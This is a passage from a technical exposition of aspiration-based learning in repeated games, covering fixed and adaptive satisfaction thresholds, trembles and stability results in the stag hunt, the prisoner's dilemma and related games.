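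Izquierdo's results give a rule of thumb for choosing a threshold in the usual social dilemmas. A player's maximin is the largest payoff it can guarantee itself whatever the partner does. If the threshold is above the maximin but below the payoff for mutual cooperation, then mutual cooperation is the only outcome that can satisfy both players in the prisoner's dilemma, chicken and the usual kind of stag hunt. The rule fails in the running example, where a player can guarantee 3 by choosing B but (B,B) pays 4. A threshold of 3.5 is then above the maximin and still admits both equilibria. The rule holds in the safe-B variant, where B guarantees 4.

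Choosing a threshold in the right band also takes more knowledge than these learners have. Whoever sets it must know that a payoff of 5 is available and that 4 is not good enough, which is close to knowing the answer. This is the main reason for letting thresholds follow past payoffs.

### Stumbling into cooperation

Macy and Flache applied the rule to three social dilemmas. In each game both players prefer a partner who cooperates, but the games differ in why a player might defect.

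| Game | Both cooperate | Lone defector | Both defect | Lone cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Chicken | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Stag hunt | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Macy and Flache paired identical players, most often with a threshold of 2 and a step size of 0.5. A threshold of 2 lies halfway between the payoffs and makes mutual cooperation the only outcome that satisfies both players in each of the three games. In much of their analysis, they varied the settings and measured the share of runs that locked in to mutual cooperation, which reached 100% in some settings.

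In the prisoner's dilemma, when both players defect, each gets 1, is disappointed and becomes more inclined to cooperate. A lone defection, as described earlier, makes both more inclined to defect. These effects balance when each player cooperates about 37% of the time. Play hovers around there until both players happen to cooperate several times in a row. Each joint cooperation gives each player 3, which satisfies both and makes the next one more likely. Three in a row raise each player's probability of cooperating from 37% to 73%. Macy had earlier named this process, in which players collude without intending to, "stochastic collusion", a term Flache and Macy also use in comparing theories of solidarity in social exchange.

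How soon a pair reaches cooperation depends on the step size. At a step size of 0.5, a pair at the balance point has about a 1.6% chance of cooperating jointly three times in a row. At 1/16, the same rise in the probability of cooperating takes 27 joint cooperations in a row, which has a chance below one in a trillion. This is why the slow pairs described earlier had still not reached cooperation after two million rounds.

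Macy and Flache's lock-in rates puzzled Izquierdo and colleagues, because strictly speaking lock-in is impossible. Under this rule, a probability that starts below 1 can approach 1 but never reach it, so after any finite number of rounds a player could still defect. If a simulated pair reaches exactly 1, the computer has probably rounded. Both players can still cooperate forever, even though each could have defected in any round. The economist Jörgen Weibull supplied a way to compute the probability of this. For two players who each start with a 90% probability of cooperating, with a threshold of 2 and a step size of 0.5, it is about 44%.

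Near mutual cooperation, each player's probability of cooperating usually rises slightly but falls on average. Suppose both players cooperate with probability 0.95. About 90% of the time they both cooperate, and each probability rises by about 0.01. But about 9.5% of the time exactly one of them defects, and both probabilities fall to 0.475. The average change is therefore a fall of about 0.03. Izquierdo and colleagues call it a "fascinating puzzle" that the average movement points away from the state where play eventually ends.

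The same arithmetic shows that in the stag hunt it matters a lot where a threshold lies between 4 and 5. With a threshold of 4.5, a payoff of 5 is barely satisfactory, and with a step size of 0.5 it moves the probability of the chosen action only 7% of the way to 1. Starting at 50:50, the chance that both players choose A in every round from the first is about one in 13 million. With a threshold of 4.1, the chance is about one in 3,400. Both pairs will end at (A,A), but players get there much sooner when the threshold is just high enough to make (B,B) unsatisfactory than when it is close to 5.

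### Where slow learners linger

The balance point at 37% is a self-correcting equilibrium. Macy and Flache define this as a point where the expected change in each player's probabilities is zero and both satisfying and disappointing payoffs still occur. Izquierdo and colleagues found this definition too loose because it also admits tipping points, which play moves away from after the slightest deviation. They also require that play starting close to the point moves back towards it. Formally, the point must be a stable resting point of the differential equation that describes the average motion, just as the replicator dynamics describe the average motion of Cross's rule.

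This gives three phases, whose names come from work by Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson. In the medium run, play follows the differential equation from its starting point. In the long run, it lingers near the first equilibrium it meets. In the ultralong run, it reaches its final state. With large steps, the phases are hard to distinguish and the pair soon reaches the final state.

Izquierdo states that, for any fixed value of the step size times the number of rounds, play stays as close as one likes to the path of the differential equation with a probability that approaches 1 as the step size shrinks. The typical gap shrinks with the square root of the step size. A pair of players with half the step size therefore needs twice as many rounds to cover the same stretch of path, but follows it more closely. If the number of rounds grows fast enough that the product also grows without limit as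 the step size shrinks, play spends nearly all of those rounds close to the point where the path ends.

None of this holds if the step size is fixed and the game goes on long enough. In the prisoner's dilemma with a threshold of 2, the differential equation's path ends at 37% cooperation from every starting point except certain cooperation, yet every pair eventually settles on cooperation. Roth and Erev's rule doesn't have this problem because its steps shrink.

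In the stag hunt, the differential equation shows that the height of the threshold matters even where the first table lists the same two equilibria. Let both players choose A with the same probability p. For a threshold between 1 and 3, the expected change in p is proportional to

$$p(1-p)\big[(3-T)\,p-(4-T)(1-p)\big]$$

The bracket equals zero at the tipping point, p = (4 − T)/(7 − 2T). The tipping point is 60% when T is 1 (the same as under payoff reinforcement), 67% when T is 2 and 75% when T is 2.5, and it approaches 100% as T approaches 3. Similar formulas cover the other ranges.

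| Threshold | Where slow learners who start alike go first |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | (A,A) if they start above 60% A, otherwise (B,B) |
| Between 1 and 3 | (A,A) if they start above a tipping point that rises from 60% to 100%, otherwise (B,B) |
| Between 3 and 3.5 | (B,B) |
| Between 3.5 and 4 | A mixture, with A at most a third of the time |
| Between 4 and 5 | A mixture, with A 33% to 45% of the time, before eventually reaching (A,A) |
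| Above 5 | A mixture, with A 45% to 50% of the time, for good |

A moderate threshold therefore favors the risk-dominant equilibrium more than having no threshold does, because of the same asymmetry seen in the prisoner's dilemma. When a player nearly always chooses A, another payoff of 5 can barely raise the probability of choosing A, but a single payoff of 1 lowers it in proportion to its current value. At (B,B) a partner's deviation hurts much less, since the B player still gets 3, which is satisfactory if the threshold is below 3.

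Izquierdo proves a general version of this last point. A strict Nash equilibrium that satisfies both players attracts nearby play under the differential equation if at least one player could deviate and leave the other satisfied. Slow learners who come close to such an equilibrium will stay. Satisfactory outcomes that aren't Nash equilibria, such as the mismatches when the threshold is below 1, are unstable under the same equation. Stability thus depends on how a deviation affects the other player, which becomes central once thresholds have to match payoffs.

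A later simulation study, *Ethnic markers and the emergence of group-specific norms*, applies the same rule to a whole population playing a coordination game. It reports that Macy and Flache found players coordinated much more often when the threshold let payoffs both satisfy and disappoint, while other thresholds led to failures. This fits the stag hunt table, where mismatches can last under a very low threshold and no outcome lasts under a very high one. With thresholds in between, though, players reach some equilibrium more easily than they reach the better one.

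### When players make mistakes

When players sometimes make mistakes, play can no longer settle permanently, but self-reinforcing equilibria still attract it, and play spends more time near them as mistakes become rarer. How stable an equilibrium is depends on the step size. Izquierdo and colleagues simulated the prisoner's dilemma with a threshold of 2 and one mistake per thousand choices. Pairs with a step size of 0.5 occasionally left mutual cooperation but soon returned. With a step size of 0.25, pairs that left cooperation usually took many rounds to return. With larger steps, each mistake moves players further from cooperation, but they return much faster.

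In the stag hunt, a threshold between 4 and 5 makes (A,A) the only outcome where the pair can settle, but the pair may not stay there long. Suppose the threshold is 4.5, the step size is 0.5, and both players are certain to choose A. If one of them plays B by mistake, the partner receives 1, and its probability of choosing A drops from 1 to 0.5. The chance that both then play A in every later round, barring further mistakes, is about one in 3,700. Otherwise the pair drifts down towards the mixture and has to wait for another long run of (A,A) to happen by chance. If each player makes one mistake in a thousand rounds, a stay at (A,A) lasts about 500 rounds. The wait for the next stay is far longer, so this pair would spend most of its time elsewhere.

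With a threshold of 2, counting the mistakes needed to leave each outcome favors (B,B), just as it favors mutual defection in Izquierdo and colleagues' analysis of the prisoner's dilemma. If one player mistakenly plays B at (A,A), that player gets 3 and is satisfied, while the partner gets 1 and is disappointed. At a step size of 0.5, both players' probabilities of A fall to 83%. That is above the tipping point, so the pair often recovers, but sometimes it slides to (B,B). If one player mistakenly plays A at (B,B), that player gets 1 and the partner gets 3. Both results reinforce B, which the players already choose, so their probabilities don't change. Leaving (B,B) takes two mistakes in the same round.

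When the threshold is between 3 and 4, counting mistakes no longer distinguishes the equilibria, because one mistake can start an escape from either. A partner who gets 3 at (B,B) is now disappointed too, though with a threshold of 3.5 the shortfall is only a fifth as large as a stag hunter's after a mistake at (A,A). Which equilibrium the pair favors then depends on how large the steps are and how long recovery takes.

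## Thresholds that follow past payoffs

A learner who sees only its own payoffs cannot know that its threshold should lie between 4 and 5, but it can use a running average of those payoffs as its threshold. A pair that has long played (B,B) then expects about 4, and a pair that has long played (A,A) expects about 5. Neither equilibrium disappoints the learners, so the thresholds alone don't select one. *Evolving Aspirations and Cooperation* (Karandikar, Mookherjee and colleagues, 1998) showed that rare random shifts in the thresholds can break the tie, and that these shifts favor the efficient outcome.

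### Stay if satisfied, otherwise perhaps switch

A player in this model remembers its last action, the payoff it got and its aspiration level, and has no propensities. It always repeats a satisfactory action and may drop a disappointing one, with a higher probability the further the payoff fell below its aspiration level.

Chasparis and colleagues use a version with simple formulas. Let u be the payoff in round t and ρ the aspiration level. The aspiration level moves by

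$$\rho(t+1) = \rho(t) + \varepsilon\,[u(t) - \rho(t)] + r(t)$$

where ε is the step size and r is the tremble. In most rounds r is 0. With a small probability λ it is a random number between −ζ and ζ. A cap keeps ρ within a range slightly wider than the range of payoffs. The probability of repeating the action is

$$\begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } u \ge \rho\\ \max\{h,\; 1 - c\,(\rho - u)\} & \text{if } u < \rho \end{cases}$$

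The constant c sets how strongly a player reacts to a shortfall. Because h is a small positive number, even a very disappointed player sometimes keeps the same action. With c = 0.2, a stag hunter who expects 4 switches with probability 20% after getting 3 and 60% after getting 1.

The exact shape of the second formula's curve matters little. In *Aspiration Adaptation in the Ultimatum Minigame*, Napel (2002) applies the 1998 rule with any continuous curve that starts to fall as soon as the payoff is too low, does not fall infinitely fast and never reaches zero. Napel suggests everyday causes for the trembles, such as a good or bad experience in another game, seeing other people's results, the weather or a bad night's sleep.

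The condition that the curve never reaches zero matters. Suppose disappointed players always switched. If one player at (A,A) tried B, that player would get 3 and the other would get 1. Both would be disappointed and switch, and they would keep swapping roles while their aspirations sank. With a step size of 0.01, aspirations would take about 110 rounds to fall from 5 to 3. The player choosing B would then be content with 3 and stay, the other would switch to B, and the pair would settle at (B,B). A little inertia lets one player switch while the other stays, which is the only way to get from a mismatch to an equilibrium.

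This may partly explain why Posch, Pichler and Sigmund (1998), in *The Efficiency of Adapting Aspiration Levels*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. In their model, a player repeats a move if and only if the last payoff met the aspiration level. Their results for two-player, two-action games suggest that in many social interactions, rules based only on a player's own payoff are not enough to reach an efficient outcome.

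### The theorem and the games it covers

Karandikar and colleagues' theorem covers games with two players and two actions each. If aspirations adjust slowly enough and tremble rarely enough, both players cooperate most of the time in the long run, wherever they begin. In the stag hunt, cooperating means playing A.

In an earlier working paper, *Evolving aspirations and cooperation*, the same four economists (Ray, Mookherjee and colleagues, 1996) announced the result for the prisoner's dilemma. Debraj Ray's summary of the published article adds coordination games and games of common interest. Matsui and Cho (2008), in *Matching, Repeated Game and Aspiration*, describe the class as symmetric games with an efficient outcome in which both players take the same action (a "pure symmetric efficient state"). This includes the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma, but excludes games whose only efficient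 outcomes require the players to take different actions.

Other ways of averaging payoffs and adding noise give similar results. In Cho and Matsui (2005), *Learning aspiration in repeated games*, a player's threshold is the plain average of all past payoffs, so the step size shrinks to about 1/t after t rounds. Their noise affects actions instead of thresholds. According to Chasparis and colleagues, two other models, by Amit Pazgal and Youngse Kim, reach the payoff-dominant outcome with probability close to one without trembles.

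### A tremble at each equilibrium

Without trembles, the players eventually settle on one outcome and repeat it forever, and each player's aspiration converges to the payoff it gets there. Any of the four outcomes can be the final one. Even a mismatch can last, because a player who keeps hunting the stag alone eventually expects a payoff of only 1. Napel calls such a state a convention. Both players get exactly what they expect, so neither has a reason to change actions.

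With c = 0.2 and a step size of 0.01, suppose play starts at (B,B) with both aspirations at 4. A downward tremble doesn't change the player's action, because 4 is still satisfactory and the aspiration climbs back. An upward tremble to 4.05 leaves the player 0.05 short, so it tries A in the next round with probability 1%. The shortfall shrinks by about 1% a round, and the player has about a 63% chance of trying A before it disappears.

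When it does, it gets 1 and the partner gets 3. Both expected about 4, so both are disappointed, and the A player is much more likely to switch than the partner. (In the safe-B variant, the partner would still get 4 and have no reason to switch.) The first row of the table shows what can happen next. The second row shows the same step after a tremble at (A,A), where both players expected 5.

| Tremble at | Aspirations | A player switches | B player switches | Next round (A,A) | Next round (B,B) | Next round a mismatch |
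|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (B,B) | about 4 | 60% | 20% | 8% | 48% | 44% |
| (A,A) | about 5 | 80% | 40% | 8% | 48% | 44% |

The last three columns happen to agree for these payoffs. From a mismatch, the pair reaches (B,B) before (A,A) six times out of seven in both cases, but the cases differ in what happens after that.

After a tremble at (B,B), one pair of players in seven reaches (A,A) before returning to (B,B). Each player in that pair gets 5 after expecting about 4, so both are satisfied and repeat A, and their aspirations climb towards 5. The other six pairs return to (B,B), and the next upward tremble gives them another chance to reach (A,A).

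If a tremble at (A,A) leads the players to (B,B), the search continues. Both get 4 but still expect almost 5, so each switches with probability 20% in the next round. With probability 4% they both switch and return to (A,A). With probability 32% only one switches, which produces another mismatch and another chance of reaching (A,A). If aspirations stayed at 5, the search would last about 18 rounds on average and always end at (A,A).

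Aspirations do not stay at 5, and once they have fallen to about 4, the players can settle at (B,B). A player who received 1, the worst payoff in the game, in every round would need 29 rounds for their aspiration to fall from 5 to 4. The two players cannot both receive 1 in the same round, so at least 41 rounds must pass before both aspirations have fallen that far. It usually takes much longer, because the pair spends many of those rounds at (B,B), where each aspiration moves only 1% of the remaining distance to 4 per round. At this step size, roughly one search in twenty settles at (B,B) before finding (A,A).

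### How slow is slow enough

An attempt to escape (B,B) ends within a few rounds, so the step size hardly affects its odds of success. The search that starts at (A,A) must last until aspirations have fallen, which takes ten times as many rounds when the step size is one tenth as large. The table gives approximate odds, still with c = 0.2.

| Step size | A try of A at (B,B) leads to (A,A) | A try of B at (A,A) leads to (B,B) |
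|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 14% | 55% |
| 0.01 | 14% | 5% |
| 0.001 | 14% | less than one in a billion |

An upward tremble of a given size is equally likely to cause a try at either equilibrium, so where the pair spends its time depends on the two columns. With a step size of 0.05, the pair spends about four fifths of its time at (B,B). With 0.01, it spends about 70% of its time at (A,A), and with 0.001 it almost never leaves (A,A) for good. Slow updating also helps the pair leave (B,B) in a way the table doesn't show. With a step size of 0.001, a player whose aspiration has trembled to 4.05 tries A about five times before the tremble wears off.

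The theorem therefore depends heavily on the condition "slowly enough". Two players with this rule favor the risk-dominant equilibrium when their memory is short and the payoff-dominant one when it is long. The switch occurs at a step size of around 0.015 here, though that value would change with the payoffs and with c.

### The prisoner's dilemma

The same rule also leads to (C,C) in the prisoner's dilemma, where (C,C) is not an equilibrium. Suppose both players expect 3 and one of them tries D. That player gets 4 and is satisfied, but the partner gets 1 and soon switches to D. Now both get 2 while still expecting about 3, so each is inclined to try something else. Only (C,C) satisfies two players who both expect 3, so they keep searching until they both play C in the same round or their aspirations fall to 2. If aspirations update slowly, the players are far more likely to reach (C,C) first.

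Players can leave (D,D) when one player's aspiration trembles above 2. That player tries C and gets 1, while the partner gets 4 and keeps playing D. The partner's aspiration meanwhile rises above 2, so when the first player returns to D, the partner is dissatisfied with 2 and may try C in turn. This raises the first player's aspiration. Eventually both may try C in the same round, and the payoff of 3 satisfies them both.

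Izquierdo and colleagues' simulations of the prisoner's dilemma with a fixed threshold and mistaken actions suggested the opposite, that mutual defection was the only stochastically stable outcome. With thresholds that follow past payoffs, the pair no longer learns to defect from a single defection, because the defector's aspiration doesn't stay low enough for a payoff of 2 to be satisfactory. Mutual defection can also become disappointing, which it never does for players whose threshold is fixed at 0.5. The players keep returning to (C,C), although it is not a Nash equilibrium, because no other outcome satisfies both players when they each expect 3. In the stag hunt, they return to (A,A) because no other outcome satisfies both players when they each expect 5.

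### When several outcomes are efficient

Napel applied the 1998 rule to a small bargaining game outside the symmetric class. A proposer either offers an equal split, which gives each player 2, or asks for 3 and leaves 1 for the responder. The responder can reject the unequal offer, and then both get 0. Napel proves that when trembles are rare and updating is slow, the players almost always reach one of the two splits. Depending on how far aspirations can tremble at each split, they may spend nearly all their time at the equal one, nearly all of it at the unequal one, or some at each.

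Napel also simulated the game far from these limits, with a tremble every 20 rounds per player and aspirations that closed a fifth of the gap to the latest payoff each round. Over 20 million rounds, bargaining broke down in only 1.5%, while the players split equally in about 62% and unequally in about 37%. A player with more inertia did better, but bargaining broke down more often when both players had more inertia.

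Fast updating can still do harm in other games. Breakdown pays 0, so aspirations have to fall a long way before it satisfies anyone. In the stag hunt, (B,B) pays 4, so aspirations only have to fall from 5 to 4. An aspiration that closed a fifth of the gap each round would cover most of that distance in a handful of rounds, long before the pair was likely to find (A,A) again.

### A mistake in the 1998 proof

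The reasoning so far has assumed that the effects of one tremble end before the next arrives, and the formal proof has to justify this. When trembles are very rare, the players have nearly always settled on an outcome by the time the next one comes, so it should be enough to record the sequence of outcomes they settle on. Aspirations can be any number in a range, so the original process has infinitely many states. For the stag hunt, recording only the settled outcomes reduces it to a process with four.

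Chasparis and colleagues found that the corresponding theorem of 1998 relied on the strong Feller property, which the process doesn't have. This property requires that the chance of landing in any given set of states changes only gradually when the starting point changes slightly. It fails at (B,B) when one player trembles and the partner does not. If the partner's aspiration was exactly 4, the probability that it is exactly 4 in the next round is 1. If it was even slightly different, such as 4.001, that probability is 0.

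Their repair uses the ordinary Feller property, which the process does have. This property requires only that the expected value of any continuous quantity, such as next round's aspiration level, changes continuously with the starting state. To make up for the weaker assumption, they prove more about play without trembles. From every starting state, the probability that no player ever changes action again is at least some fixed positive number. If a player does change action, the same bound applies from the new state, so play eventually settles with probability 1. Because the bound is the same for every starting state, play also settles at a comparable speed from all of them, which the limit argument needs.

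The reduction to a finite process therefore holds. As the probability of a tremble goes to zero, the share of time spent at each outcome converges to the stationary distribution of that process, which is unique because trembles can eventually lead from any outcome to any other.

### More than two players

The repaired proof also removes the restriction to two players with two actions. Others had already wanted to use the rule in larger games. *Satisficing Multi-Agent Learning* (Crandall and Goodrich, 2008) notes that the 1998 model covered only a small set of games. *Learning To Cooperate in a Social Dilemma* (Stimpson and Goodrich, 2003) says that the 1998 convergence proof does not apply to its modified rule for many agents.

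Chasparis and colleagues prove that, for any number of players, the share of time spent outside a chosen set of target outcomes goes to zero as the step size does. The game must be a strict coordination game, which they define by the first three conditions below. The fourth condition can hold in either of two ways. The right-hand column shows whether each condition holds for the stag hunt with (A,A) as the target.

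| Condition | In the stag hunt |
|---|---|
| Every player earns strictly more at a target than at any other outcome | 5 against at most 4 |
| At any outcome that is neither a target nor a Nash equilibrium, some player can gain by switching without hurting anyone | A lone A player who switches to B raises both payoffs to 4 |
| At any other Nash equilibrium, players can deviate one after another so that each time the deviators and the next player in line are worse off than at the equilibrium | One player tries A at (B,B), and the payoffs fall from 4 to 1 and 3 |
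| Either players' payoffs at the same outcome differ by less than the smallest gap in the first row, or every target gives each player its highest payoff in the game | The first fails, since payoffs at a mismatch differ by 2 and the gap is 1. The second holds |

The third condition guarantees a way out of the inferior equilibrium by requiring that one player's experiment disappoint the next player, whose search disappoints the next, until everyone is looking for something better. The first condition ensures that reaching a target satisfies every player. The prisoner's dilemma fails the first condition with (C,C) as the target, because a lone defector earns 4. This more general theorem therefore doesn't cover the prisoner's dilemma, although the two-player theorem of 1998 does.

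Trembles also have to be small. Suppose a tremble at (A,A) raises one player's aspiration from 5 to 5 + ζ. Even (A,A) won't satisfy that player until the aspiration falls back to 5. Each round away from (A,A) lowers this aspiration by at least ε, because the payoff is at least 1 below it, and can lower the partner's aspiration by as much as 4ε. By the time the first player's aspiration has fallen by ζ, the partner's may have fallen by 4ζ. The payoff gap between (A,A) and (B,B) is 1 in the stag hunt, and the proof requires the partner's drop to be less than a quarter of that gap, so ζ must be less than 1/16, or about 0.06.

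The step size has an upper bound too, which also works out at 1/16 in the stag hunt. The bound only makes sure that aspirations do not fall too far while the players are escaping from (B,B). A step size of 0.05 satisfies it, and yet at that speed the pair spends most of its time at (B,B). Efficiency comes from taking the step size towards zero. In the proof, the chance that a tremble at a target leads to a permanent departure is at most

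$$(1-\gamma)^{N}, \qquad N = \left\lfloor \frac{\Delta_{\min}}{4\,\varepsilon\,\Delta_{\max}} \right\rfloor$$

where γ is a lower bound on the chance of finding a target in any one round of the search, Δ_min is the gap in the table's first row and Δ_max is the largest difference between any two payoffs a player can get. In the stag hunt these are 1 and 4, so N is 6 when the step size is 0.01 and 62 when it is 0.001. The proof counts far fewer rounds than the players actually have, but it shows why the danger shrinks exponentially as updating slows down.

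The theorem does not determine how the players divide their time among several targets. Chasparis and colleagues address this separately for symmetric games, showing that players competing for a shared resource end up succeeding equally often.

### The order of the limits

The result holds in the limit as the number of rounds goes to infinity first, then the probability of a tremble goes to zero, and finally the step size goes to zero. Trembles must therefore be rare even compared with the slow pace at which aspirations adjust. With a step size of 0.001, an aspiration needs almost 700 rounds to close half the gap to a steady payoff, so the trembles should be many thousands of rounds apart.

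If the step size went to zero first, trembles would accumulate faster than payoffs could correct them. Suppose a player trembles once in 100 rounds, by up to 0.05 in either direction, and has a step size of one in a million. Without the cap, its aspiration would typically be about 2 units away from its past payoffs. In a game whose payoffs run from 1 to 5, such an aspiration carries almost no information about the payoffs, so the argument for (A,A) fails.

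### Six nodes in a ring

Chasparis and colleagues simulated the rule on a communication network of six nodes in a ring. Each node can set up links to receive messages from either neighbor, both or neither, so there are 4,096 possible networks. A node earns 1 for every other node whose messages can reach it, directly or through others, and loses 1/8 for each link it sets up. The best networks are the two wheels, in which every node receives from the neighbor on the same side, so messages travel all the way round. Each node has one link and earns 5 − 1/8 = 4.875.

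The game also has inferior equilibria. For example, the nodes can form a line, with neighbors linked in both directions and no link between the first node and the last. Every node is still connected to every other, but the four in the middle each maintain two links and so earn only 4.75. None of them can drop a link without losing its connection to at least one other node.

The simulation used c = 0.2, h = 0.01 and trembles of up to 0.01, with both the step size and the tremble probability at 0.001. In the reported run, the frequency with which the nodes played a wheel approached one, and their aspirations converged to 4.875. The simulation also tracked how far messages had to travel. In a wheel, a node's distances from the other five nodes are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 steps, which total 15, and the average inverse of the total distance approached 1/15.

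The run falls outside the theorem in two ways. The first, which Chasparis and colleagues point out, is that this is not a strict coordination game. The two end nodes of the line have only one link each and earn 4.875, the same as in a wheel, so a wheel is not strictly better for everyone. The line can still turn into a wheel. If the first node switches its link to the last node, it loses nothing, and the second node can then drop one of its two links and gain 1/8. The third node can then do the same, and so on around the ring until only a wheel is left.

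The second departure concerns the order of limits. With six nodes that each tremble with probability 0.001, a tremble occurs about every 167 rounds. That is far more often than the theorem allows, since an aspiration needs much longer to settle. The wheel probably held up because the trembles were so small that, on their own, they would push an aspiration only about 0.004 away from the payoff, compared with a link cost of 0.125.

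## Which outcomes can last once thresholds match payoffs

Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray (2001), in *Reinforcement Learning in Repeated Interaction Games*, divide play into long blocks of rounds. A player keeps the same threshold throughout a block, then adjusts it according to the gap between the threshold and the block's average payoff. Within a block, players learn much as in Bush and Mosteller's rule.

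Bendor and colleagues (1994) cite psychological evidence that aspirations adapt to experience, and say that aspirations adapt more slowly than behaviour. Bendor and colleagues (1998) offer another interpretation, in which each block is a generation of players who inherit a threshold based on earlier generations' average earnings.

If the thresholds ever stop moving, each must equal the average payoff its owner earns. But the thresholds also influence how the players behave and hence what they earn. In the stag hunt, two players with a threshold of 4.5 end up at (A,A) and earn 5, so their thresholds can't stay at 4.5. The 1994 paper contains a proof that there is always some pair of thresholds equal to the average payoffs they produce. With trembles, every pair of thresholds leads to exactly one long-run average payoff for each player, and these averages change smoothly as the thresholds change,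 so a standard fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a pair exists.

### Why matching is not enough

The matching requirement allows every pure outcome, in which each player chooses a single action with certainty. As with thresholds that follow every payoff, players who expect exactly what they get have no reason to change. The requirement even allows one player to hunt stag while the other hunts hare, if the stag hunter's threshold is 1 and the hare hunter's is 3.

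The matching requirement excludes many mixtures. Suppose two stag hunters split their time equally between (A,A) and (B,B), for an average of 4.5 each. With thresholds of 4.5, only (A,A) satisfies them both, so they would settle there and earn 5. Bendor and colleagues prove more generally that, when trembles are vanishingly rare, a pair of average payoffs cannot last if some pure outcome pays both players more and neither average equals a payoff in the table. By contrast, folk theorems, the classic results on repeated games between patient players who plan ahead, allow almost any averages that give each player more than it could guarantee itself.

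### One small disturbance

Bendor and colleagues use a test to narrow down the pure outcomes. They start at a settled outcome with matching thresholds and disturb one player once, so that the player gives every action some small chance. The outcome is stable if play eventually returns to it. The 1994 paper instead uses recurring trembles that become vanishingly rare, and the 2001 model has small random disturbances and inertia, a chance that a player's inclinations stay the same after a payoff. An appendix to the 1998 paper shows how closely the results of the one-off test match those under persistent trembles.

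A mismatch fails the test whichever player moves. The stag hunter's threshold is 1 and the hare hunter's is 3. If the stag hunter tries B, both players get 4 and drift to (B,B). If the hare hunter tries A instead, both get 5 and drift to (A,A). Either payoff exceeds both thresholds, so nothing pushes the players back.

A lone learner would never stay with an inferior action under this test. Suppose one action always yields 4 and another always yields 5. A learner used to 4 who tries the other action gets 5, is satisfied and keeps it. In the 1994 paper, Bendor and colleagues note that matching thresholds always lead a lone learner in such a predictable environment to the highest payoff. Two learners can settle on other outcomes because each one's experiments change what the other receives.

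### Efficient or protected

In the main result of their 2001 article, Bendor and colleagues show that thresholds and play can both settle at a pure outcome only if each player gets at least its maximin, the most it can guarantee itself. The outcome must also be either Pareto-efficient or a protected Nash equilibrium, meaning a Nash equilibrium in which neither player can hurt the other by deviating.

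The maximin condition holds because a player earning less than its maximin has an action whose payoff would always exceed its threshold. Once a disturbance leads the player to try that action, the player has no reason to give it up.

An efficient outcome survives because no other outcome, ties aside, gives both players what they expect. If a disturbance leaves one or both of them disappointed and searching, the search continues until they find the old outcome again.

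At a protected equilibrium that is also strict, one player's deviation does not start a search. The player who deviated earns less than before and becomes less inclined to deviate again, while the partner earns at least as much as before and keeps playing the same action.

In an inefficient equilibrium without this protection, one player's deviation also disappoints the partner, so both try other actions at the same time. They may eventually reach an outcome that gives both a higher payoff than they expected, and that outcome then reinforces itself.

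The converse needs slightly stronger conditions. Any Pareto-efficient pair of actions can last if it gives each player strictly more than its maximin. A player that got exactly its maximin could drift to the action that guarantees this payoff and stay satisfied there, however dissatisfied its partner was. Any protected Nash equilibrium can last if it is strict, a condition the 1998 paper includes in the definition. Otherwise, a player could drift to another action with the same payoff and have no reason to return.

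| Game | Outcome | Payoffs | Maximin | Pareto-efficient | Protected | Can it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | (A,A) | 5, 5 | 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| | (B,B) | 4, 4 | 3 | No | No | No |
| | (A,B) | 1, 3 | 3 | No | No | No |
| Safe-B variant | (A,A) | 5, 5 | 4 | Yes | No | Yes |
| | (B,B) | 4, 4 | 4 | No | Yes | Yes |
| | (A,B) | 1, 4 | 4 | No | No | No |
| Prisoner's dilemma | (C,C) | 3, 3 | 2 | Yes | No | Yes |
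| | (D,D) | 2, 2 | 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| | (C,D) | 1, 4 | 2 | Yes | No | No |

In the last row, the outcome is Pareto-efficient, since any change would cost the defector something. Only the maximin condition excludes it.

When two players always receive the same payoff as each other, a deviation that hurts one also hurts the other. Bendor and colleagues find that, as a result, only the efficient pair of actions is stable.

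The 1994 paper's proof that efficient outcomes can last shows how thresholds and tremble rates are related. Suppose both stag hunters have a threshold of 4.95. Without trembles they always end at (A,A), so with very rare trembles they average almost 5. If they trembled in every round, and their probabilities were chosen evenly at each restart, they would average only 3.25. Some tremble rate in between gives them an average of exactly 4.95. Moving the threshold closer to 5 requires rarer trembles, and in the limit the players always play (A,A) and expect 5.

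That argument does not establish how quickly play settles. As with the fixed thresholds discussed earlier, a threshold just below 5 makes settling at (A,A) extremely slow, and the trembles have to be rarer still. The result is safer to read as a list of outcomes that could last than as a forecast for games of realistic length.

### Hunting hare with and without a safe payoff

In the running example, suppose both players have long played (B,B) and expect 4. If one of them tries A, that player gets 1 and the partner gets 3. The partner's disappointment is mild, but with a step size of 0.5 it raises the partner's probability of playing A from zero to about 17%.

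From here, the pair cannot return to being certain of playing B. Another round of (B,B) pays 4, which exactly matches both thresholds and leaves the probabilities unchanged. Another mismatch makes the lone A player less likely to play A but the B player more likely to. Only (A,A) makes both players more likely to repeat their action, so a long enough run of it eventually settles them there permanently. The 1994 paper reaches the same conclusion, that only the efficient equilibrium lasts, for every coordination game of this shape in which a lone deviation from the inferior equilibrium lowers the partner's payoff.

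In the safe-B variant, hunting hare pays 4 whatever the partner does. A player who tries A at (B,B) still gets 1, but the partner still gets 4 and doesn't respond. Each time the player tries A, its probability of trying A again halves. If that probability starts at 10%, the player waits about 10 rounds on average before the first try, then 20, then 40. Play returns to (B,B), so both equilibria can last. The only difference from the running example is that a hare hunter there loses 1 when the partner goes after the stag, and that small loss gets the pair out of the worse equilibrium.

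Whether an outcome can last does not depend on risk dominance. In the running example, (B,B) is risk-dominant but cannot last. Bendor and colleagues point out that an outcome that is not risk-dominant can also last. Suppose (A,A) pays 10 each, (B,B) pays 4 each, and a mismatch pays 1 to the A player and 5 to the B player. Playing A is better whenever the partner plays A more than 37.5% of the time, so (A,A) is both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant. Yet (B,B) can last, because a partner who deviates to A raises the other player's payoff from 4 to 5.

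The theorem by Chasparis and colleagues for many players whose thresholds move during play does not apply to the safe-B variant. It requires that the partner be worse off when one player tries A at (B,B), because the proof relies on the partner's disappointment to move play away from (B,B). In the safe-B variant the partner's payoff doesn't change, so the theorem can't rule out (B,B), but this doesn't prove that (B,B) is selected.

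### Where the thresholds start

When more than one outcome can last, the initial thresholds help determine which one does. According to Bendor and colleagues, play converges to each of these outcomes from a range of starting thresholds, not just a few isolated values.

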